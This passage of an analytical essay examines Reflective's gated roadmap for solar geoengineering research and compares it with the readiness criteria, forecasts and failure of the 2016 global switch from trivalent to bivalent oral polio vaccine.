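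The two percentages are not directly comparable because the first is a cut in variance and the second is a cut in the width of a range. Width is proportional to the square root of variance, so removing 24 per cent of the variance narrows the range by only about 13 per cent. Phase 2 also looks less impressive under Reflective's method for Phase 1. Resolving all uncertainty about how much sunlight the particles block would remove 54 per cent of the variance and narrow the range by about a third. Also knowing where the particles end up would narrow it somewhat more, but probably not by two-thirds in total.

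Even these figures assume that disagreement between models is a fair measure of uncertainty. Reflective says the true uncertainty is probably larger, because the models represent particles in similar ways and may all leave out the same processes. It chose efficacy partly because it could estimate the improvement. To quantify progress on droughts or crops, it would have needed to know who will decide and what evidence they will demand.

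### Gates with the criteria left open

Before Phase 2 can begin, researchers must reduce the uncertainty of every question that Reflective rates as highly uncertain to medium, and of every medium-uncertainty question about impacts to low. Before Phase 3, they must reduce the uncertainty of all questions to low. Reflective's *About the roadmap* adds broader tests, such as whether projections indicate that at least one form of deployment would reduce climate risks and improve lives.

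These are only proposals, and Reflective wants independent stakeholders to agree on the final criteria, and on how to judge them, before the next phase begins. Gruener writes that specifying the criteria is "not our role". That is reasonable for a funder of the research, but the plan doesn't name anyone to do it.

Another problem is that the second gate requires low uncertainty about impacts before any deliberate cooling, while the detection studies suggest that many regional impacts would take decades of cooling to observe. Judges who insisted on observations could therefore never open the gate, and opening it would mean relying on models for effects that no one had seen.

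Reflective compares its phases to clinical trials, and Phase 3 to the monitoring of a drug already in use. By that stage, doctors have given the drug to many patients and compared them with others who did not take it. Blackstock and colleagues used the same comparison in 2009, but pointed out that geoengineering has no equivalent of animal tests and no group of patients. The comparison fits Phases 1 and 2 best, where scientists can repeat a release and measure each plume.

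### What experts can add

Reflective's ratings are expert judgments. For each open question, Reflective defines a measurable "what-if", such as a particular loss of ozone, so that people can estimate how likely it is. Duffey (2025), in *Reflective's uncertainty database for SAI*, invited other researchers to comment on a first version of the database, which covered physical but not social questions. In SRM360's *Towards a roadmap for sunlight reflection research*, Reflective called its scores subjective and said it planned to elicit expert views in a more structured way through 2026.

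The scores can depend on which models are available. In the same article, Reflective rated uncertainty about particle size as medium, noting that the latest models agreed fairly well but could all be wrong. Reflective's *Aerosol Size Distribution* now reports that models differ by about a factor of two. A gate that depends on such ratings could open because a few models had converged, even if nobody had learned anything about the real stratosphere.

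Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger (2019) surveyed more than 700 climate negotiators and scientists about geoengineering. Those who expected severe worldwide damage from climate change were more opposed to geoengineering than others, while those who expected severe damage in their own country were more supportive. The survey measured preferences, not forecasts, but the results suggest that an expert panel's advice could depend on where its members live.

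The trials could improve later forecasts. Before each release, organisers could ask experts to predict the size of the particles a month later or how far they would spread, and use these as seed questions in Cooke's classical model. The questions would test knowledge of particles, but an expert who predicts a plume well may still know little about the monsoon.

### The case against outdoor trials

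Many scientists long avoided the subject. In *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), the climate scientist Jessica Wan says geoengineering had been "pretty taboo", largely because people saw it as a way to deter cuts in emissions. Blackstock and colleagues list the concern about emissions as one of four common objections. The others are that the climate is too complex for any intervention to be safe, that countries would quarrel over the ideal temperature, and that people should not deliberately alter the climate at all.

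Opponents may object to even a harmless trial because of what it could lead to. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment for a later experiment. The flight would have released no particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected along with environmental groups, and the project's advisory committee recommended a delay. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without conducting any flights.

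Blackstock and colleagues answer that research could either strengthen or weaken efforts to cut emissions. If it showed that the side effects were severe or impossible to predict, politicians would lose an excuse for delay. If the side effects looked small, the temptation to delay would grow, although the oceans would still become more acidic and a sudden stop would still be dangerous. This fairly answers the claim that research must weaken climate policy, but it doesn't show that the risk of weakening it is small.

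The worry about what comes next is harder to dismiss, because the people who run each phase will often want the next one. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that governments and companies increasingly pursue solar geoengineering for strategic advantage while regulation lags behind. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders. A gate between phases is a good answer to this worry only if the people who decide whether to proceed have nothing to gain from the next phase.

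Yahav and colleagues suggest a technical way to reduce some of the distrust between countries. Manufacturers could mark solid particles with traces of harmless elements, so that anyone who sampled the stratosphere could tell who had released them. Governments could also agree on how much sunlight to block and check compliance by measuring the layer of particles, without having to prove what caused a particular flood. These checks could expose cheating, but they would not help a farmer find out why the rains had failed. Trials of sulfur dioxide would reveal little about how these solid particles behave.

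Critics can also argue that small trials give false comfort. A release of 10 tonnes has almost no chance of revealing a danger to the monsoon, so a smooth trial is very little evidence that the danger is absent. The public may still hear that scientists have tested geoengineering and found it safe.

Defenders reply that the early trials have a different purpose. Reflective argues that outdoor experiments are probably the only credible source of evidence on some important questions. A Phase 1 release could produce evidence against solar geoengineering, for example by showing that the droplets grow so large that cooling the planet would take far more gas than expected and do more damage to the ozone layer. The detection probability for problems like this may be high, and the physical risk of the trial is close to zero.

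A government facing a climate emergency might deploy even if no tests had been done, with less idea of how much gas to inject. MacMynowski and colleagues warned in 2011 that anyone who wanted the option of deploying by 2050 would have to begin large tests decades earlier or decide without the results. If Reflective's programme started now and took the full 22 years, it would reach its last gate in 2048, before anyone had begun to measure the climate's response.

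## Readiness criteria and the 2016 polio vaccine switch

Nobody has yet had to judge whether Reflective's gates should open. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, set similar conditions in 2013 for withdrawing part of a vaccine. The withdrawal went ahead in April 2016, and its outcome is now known.

### Why every country switched at once

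The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened viruses of three types. Vaccinated children pass these viruses on, which helps immunise others. In rare cases the virus mutates and paralyses the child who received it. Where few children are immune, it can also regain strength as it spreads and start a vaccine-derived outbreak.

By 2015 the type 2 component of the oral polio vaccine seemed to do more harm than good. Nobody had detected wild type 2 virus since 1999, yet according to GPEI's *OPV Cessation*, the component caused over 90 per cent of cases in vaccine-derived outbreaks and up to 38 per cent of paralysis in vaccine recipients. Health authorities in 155 countries and territories therefore switched to an oral vaccine containing only types 1 and 3. Countries that relied on oral vaccine alone also had to add at least one dose of injected vaccine, which cannot start an outbreak because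 it contains killed virus. The injected vaccine protects children from paralysis but does little to stop the virus from spreading.

*Implementing the Synchronized Global Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Polio Vaccines* (Ramirez Gonzalez, Farrell and colleagues, 2017) explains why GPEI rejected a gradual withdrawal. Countries that stopped early would soon have had many children without immunity to type 2, while continued use of the old vaccine elsewhere would have kept producing new type 2 viruses that could reach them. A staged rollout limits harm only if the harm from each stage doesn't spread beyond it. GPEI asked every country to pick a day between 17 April and 1 May, when polio spreads least in the tropics, and all 155 had stopped using the old vaccine by 12 May.

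Switching together meant that no country could learn from another's experience. Any warning had to come from conditions checked in advance.

### The conditions

GPEI's plan had two triggers for going ahead: the eradication of wild type 2 virus and the end of persistent type 2 outbreaks. It also listed prerequisites, some of which WHO's Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE) later restated as readiness criteria. GPEI eventually commissioned two polio specialists, Molodecky and Sutter, to evaluate the switch. They graded the conditions in an annex to *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (2024).

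| Condition | Kind | Met? | Position at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild type 2 virus eradicated | Trigger | Yes | Certified in September 2015 |
| No persistent type 2 outbreaks | Trigger | No | One reported in Borno, Nigeria, on 28 April 2016 |
| Stockpile of type 2 vaccine for outbreaks | Prerequisite | No | 519 million doses instead of 750 million |
| Capacity to respond to outbreaks | Prerequisite | No | Too little vaccine to follow the planned procedures |
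| Surveillance able to find outbreaks | Prerequisite | No | Seven undetected outbreaks |
| International reporting of type 2 virus | Prerequisite | Yes | Mandatory |
| Enough of the new oral vaccine | Prerequisite | Yes | No shortages |
| Affordable injected vaccine | Prerequisite | Yes | Financial support for poorer countries |
| Injected vaccine in all countries using oral vaccine | Prerequisite and readiness | No | 49 countries without it |
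| Inventories of type 2 material | Prerequisite | No | Large quantities of vaccine still in storage |
| New oral vaccine licensed for routine use | Readiness | Yes | Approved in all countries |
| Coordinated stop by a fixed date | Other | Yes | A few countries slightly late |
| Old vaccine destroyed within three months | Other | No | Stocks left in several countries |

GPEI mostly met the conditions that it could satisfy by licensing, buying or coordinating something. Most of the conditions it missed concerned how much virus was circulating and whether anyone could stop it.

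Some conditions also measured activity instead of risk. A country could meet the condition on injected vaccine by adding a dose to its schedule, however few children received it. In high-risk countries, national coverage of that dose stayed below 80 per cent, and in many it was below 60. The surveillance standard relied partly on how many paralysed children staff investigated and how many usable stool samples they collected. A country could have good national averages on both even if nobody visited one of its districts.

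High immunity to type 2 was probably the most important condition, but nobody had defined how high it had to be, and Molodecky and Sutter do not grade it in their annex. GPEI relied on extra vaccination campaigns and on estimates that missed local pockets of unprotected children. The Democratic Republic of the Congo held two national campaigns back to back in March and April 2016, after almost a year without any. Molodecky and Sutter blame this rush for leaving immunity too low and for seeding outbreaks. In their table, however, one early Congolese outbreak starts in about November 2015, before those campaigns.

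The trigger on outbreaks became weaker as the switch approached. An outbreak counted as persistent if the same virus lineage had circulated for at least six months. Finding one between March and September 2015 was supposed to delay the switch until at least April 2017. But countries needed about a year to prepare, so in April 2015 SAGE told them to plan firmly for April 2016. By October it would consider a delay only if the risk of continued transmission was high. This shifted the burden of proof from those who wanted to go ahead to those who wanted to wait. GPEI also had no clear rule for an outbreak found after September, and news of the Borno outbreak arrived during the switch. Molodecky and Sutter call this trigger "largely met" in their main text and "not met" in their annex.

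The lack of known outbreaks was weak evidence that there were none. Surveillance found four type 2 outbreaks between March 2015 and April 2016 but missed seven others. One of those seven, in the Philippines, began around March 2014, and nobody detected it until June 2019. If there were three outbreaks and surveillance had a 4 in 11 chance of finding each, it would miss all three about a quarter of the time.

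### What the forecasters expected

Before the switch, a group of modellers estimated a 94 per cent chance of success if countries responded to outbreaks as the group recommended, with at least four rounds of vaccination, 30 days apart, each reaching 80 per cent of the target children. Actual responses typically began with two rounds, and the modellers estimated coverage in the worst areas at 15 per cent.

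Thompson, Kalkowska and Badizadegan (2023), in *Looking back at prospective modeling of outbreak response strategies*, reran the model 100 times from the conditions at the end of 2016.

| Outbreak response | Injected vaccine in poorer countries | Chance that type 2 virus dies out by the end of 2026 | Average outbreak cases, 2016–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recommended | Yes | 87–89% | 354 |
| As it happened | Yes | 34% | 13,981 |
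| As it happened, with an ideal new vaccine | Yes | 64% | 5,297 |
| As it happened | No | 3% | 62,913 |

They give the first figure as 87 per cent in their text and 89 in a table. That figure isn't fully comparable with the original 94 per cent, which came from a model that allowed countries to restart the old vaccine. Still, the poor response appears to have mattered far more than the poor starting conditions.

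The 94 per cent forecast assumed a standard of response that many countries had little prospect of reaching. Someone who thought there was an even chance of a good response should have put the chance of success at about 60 per cent, the average of 87 and 34. Nobody could have known the 34 per cent figure in 2016, because it is based on how countries later responded. But the modellers could have asked experts how likely countries were to follow the recommendations, and published a forecast for the case in which they didn't.

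The modellers had not recommended making injected vaccine a prerequisite for the switch, since it does little to stop transmission, but GPEI required it. In the rerun, the injected vaccine prevents almost 49,000 cases over the decade, mostly because the switch fails and children need the protection.

Other forecasts were accurate about the first events and wrong about what followed. The stockpile plan assumed three outbreaks in the first year and a declining risk after that. According to Molodecky and Sutter, the number of outbreaks caused by the old vaccine closely matched expectations, but the plan didn't account for responses that failed to stop outbreaks and started new ones. *Managing the risk of circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus during the endgame* predicted that without extra campaigns before the switch, there would be an outbreak with over 50 cases, and that an aggressive response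 using about 120 million doses would contain it. About six months after the switch, *Lessons From Globally Coordinated Cessation of Serotype 2 Oral Poliovirus Vaccine* found events largely consistent with the models, including an outbreak in Pakistan, where vaccination before the switch had fallen short. The accuracy of forecasts at that stage was little evidence of whether anyone could end the outbreaks.

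### From success to failure

Ramirez Gonzalez and colleagues, several of whom worked at WHO and UNICEF, called the withdrawal an "unprecedented and successful public health achievement". They were judging whether countries had stopped using the old vaccine, and on that measure they were right. In *Study shows “the switch” was a success*, Sutter, then at WHO, looked at the virus itself. He described an analysis of stool and sewage samples from 112 countries over the first 15 months, in which type 2 vaccine virus disappeared rapidly. He also warned that outbreaks in Nigeria, the Congo and the Horn of Africa were proving hard to stop.

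For two years after the switch, only four countries had cases. In the third year there were 84 cases, in the fourth 544, and in the fifth more than 1,000. Sutter later wrote the 2024 evaluation with Molodecky, and they concluded that "the switch was a failure". By then the outbreaks had paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, and GPEI had spent over $1.8 billion responding to them.

Molodecky and Sutter describe the increase in cases after the switch as tenfold. From January 2010 to April 2016 there were 318 cases in 15 countries, or about 50 a year. Cases averaged over 400 a year in the eight years after the switch, so the yearly rate rose about eightfold.

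Neither comparison includes the children whom the switch protected. The old vaccine paralysed an estimated 200 to 400 recipients a year. If type 2 caused 38 per cent of those cases, keeping it in the vaccine for eight more years would have paralysed roughly 600 to 1,200 children, and outbreaks at the earlier rate would have paralysed about 400 more. On these figures, the switch led to two or three times as many cases as keeping the old vaccine would have. This estimate is rough because nobody can observe how outbreaks would have developed without the switch, but the result is still a clear failure.

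### Why the programme could not simply go back

To stop a type 2 outbreak, health workers needed a vaccine that prevents the virus from spreading, and the best available one contained the same live type 2 virus that GPEI had just withdrawn. It could end the outbreak if enough children received it, but if a campaign missed too many, the vaccine virus could spread among them and start another. The Congo has had 26 separate type 2 outbreaks since the switch, and vaccine used inside the country started 22 of them.

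The limited stockpile made good campaigns harder to run. Manufacturers had stopped producing type 2 vaccine in bulk because of strict containment rules, so GPEI couldn't quickly replace what it used. By mid-2017 it had roughly halved the recommended number of campaigns and the number of children each should reach. Cases rose more than sixfold between the third and fourth years, but responders used about 110 million doses in each year.

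Returning the old three-type vaccine to routine use would have been easiest just after the switch. It became harder after GPEI had manufacturers' remaining stocks destroyed in the summer of 2016, and as each new group of babies grew up without immunity from the type 2 oral vaccine. The modellers had recommended restarting routine use if cases passed a set threshold, but GPEI never adopted this rule. It resumed some production of the vaccine only for outbreaks, as *Increasing Population Immunity Prior to Globally-Coordinated Cessation of Bivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine* describes.

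Since 2021, responders have mainly used nOPV2, a type 2 vaccine engineered to mutate less. It is safer, but by May 2024 it had still caused at least 15 outbreaks, with 94 cases. GPEI's *Global OPV Stockpile Strategy 2026-2029* (2026) reports that countries had received over 3.5 billion doses of type 2 vaccine for outbreaks by the end of 2025. That is almost as many doses as the world used in two years before the switch.

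### A bad response or a bad decision

Molodecky and Sutter attribute the failure mainly to poor outbreak response, and then to leaders not recognising how serious the problem had become. They point out that Pakistan and Syria used large campaigns to quickly end their first outbreaks after the switch, while Nigeria and the Congo did not. The results of Thompson and colleagues' model support this explanation. In *‘Unqualified failure’ in polio vaccine policy left thousands of kids paralyzed*, Leslie Roberts quotes Thompson on the "obvious management and leadership errors".

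The virologist Vincent Racaniello blames the decision itself, which he told the Associated Press rested on "an incorrect assumption" (ABC News, *Scientists*). The draft evaluation had found that planners underestimated how much type 2 virus was circulating and overestimated how well officials could stop it. GPEI replies that it decided on the best evidence available at the time, but accepts that it fell short in reducing the risks.

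Molodecky and Sutter's figures can't settle this dispute. The two researchers classify type 2 detections by whether the response was too small, too late or of poor quality. In the fourth year, for example, 42 per cent of detections were outside the area that two earlier campaigns had covered. These categories describe how the response failed, so they cannot show that the decision to switch was sound.

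The two explanations also overlap. The capacity to stop outbreaks was one of GPEI's prerequisites for the switch, and GPEI went ahead without it. Poor outbreak response may have caused most of the paralysis, but GPEI was relying on a good response when it decided to switch.

Delaying the switch by a year might also have left 130 to 200 children paralysed by the old vaccine. The failed switch paralysed about 3,000 more children than a successful one probably would have, so a year's delay was worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by about seven percentage points. Better immunity alone might have achieved that, judging by the rough gap between 94 and 87 per cent. A delay that also led to much better outbreak response would have been worth far more. GPEI's leaders could not have known these numbers in 2015, but they knew they had only about half of the injected vaccine they needed.

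### The next withdrawal

GPEI still intends to withdraw types 1 and 3. A failure would probably be worse this time, because type 1 paralyses about one in 200 infected people, compared with one in 2,000 for type 2. Molodecky and Sutter would allow the withdrawal only after wild polio has been eradicated and persistent vaccine-derived outbreaks of every type have ended. They would also require GPEI to show that it can end such outbreaks within six months.

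They want GPEI to define success and failure in advance and decide what it will do if the withdrawal fails. They also want critics to prepare a second plan, which would partly serve as a premortem. GPEI would then review progress every three months and reach a final verdict after two years.

The two-year deadline is questionable because the definition of failure matters more than the date of the verdict. Two years after the 2016 switch, only four countries had reported cases, and a committee counting cases could well have declared success. If it had required every outbreak to end within six months, Nigeria and the Congo would have failed the test.

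Molodecky and Sutter also suggest withdrawing by region, beginning with Europe, the Americas and the Western Pacific, and ending with the Eastern Mediterranean and Africa. This brings back the risk that synchronisation was meant to avoid, although the first regions would be those best able to cope with imported virus. An easy withdrawal in Europe would also be little evidence of how withdrawal would go in northern Nigeria.

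GPEI has not clearly accepted this advice. Its 2026 stockpile strategy still refers to a "global synchronized withdrawal", while TV360 Nigeria's *Polio Eradication* reports that SAGE's polio working group discussed a phased withdrawal in February 2026. Either way, some countries may switch to injected vaccine alone before the global withdrawal, and GPEI's *The Readiness Tool* (2026) helps them assess whether they can.

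The triggers have not been met. WHO's *Meeting of the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization, March 2026* (2026) reports that wild polio continues in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and that Nigeria has not ended its type 2 outbreaks despite repeated campaigns with nOPV2. SAGE warned that the withdrawal may be late and asked GPEI for contingency measures for further delays to eradication, but not for a withdrawal that goes wrong. GPEI now aims to certify the eradication of wild polio by the end of 2027 and to eliminate type 2 outbreaks by the end of 2029. Its Independent Monitoring Board (IMB, 2025) recorded that GPEI missed its previous deadline for both, the end of 2023.

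Molodecky and Sutter would also wait for more stable versions of the type 1 and type 3 vaccines, so that responders don't again have to fight outbreaks with a vaccine that readily starts them. SAGE does not expect developers to apply for approval of the new vaccines until 2030 or 2031. Meanwhile, GPEI has to improve its outbreak response with less money. EMPHNET's *GPEI Releases 2026 Action Plan* reports a 30 per cent budget cut for 2026.
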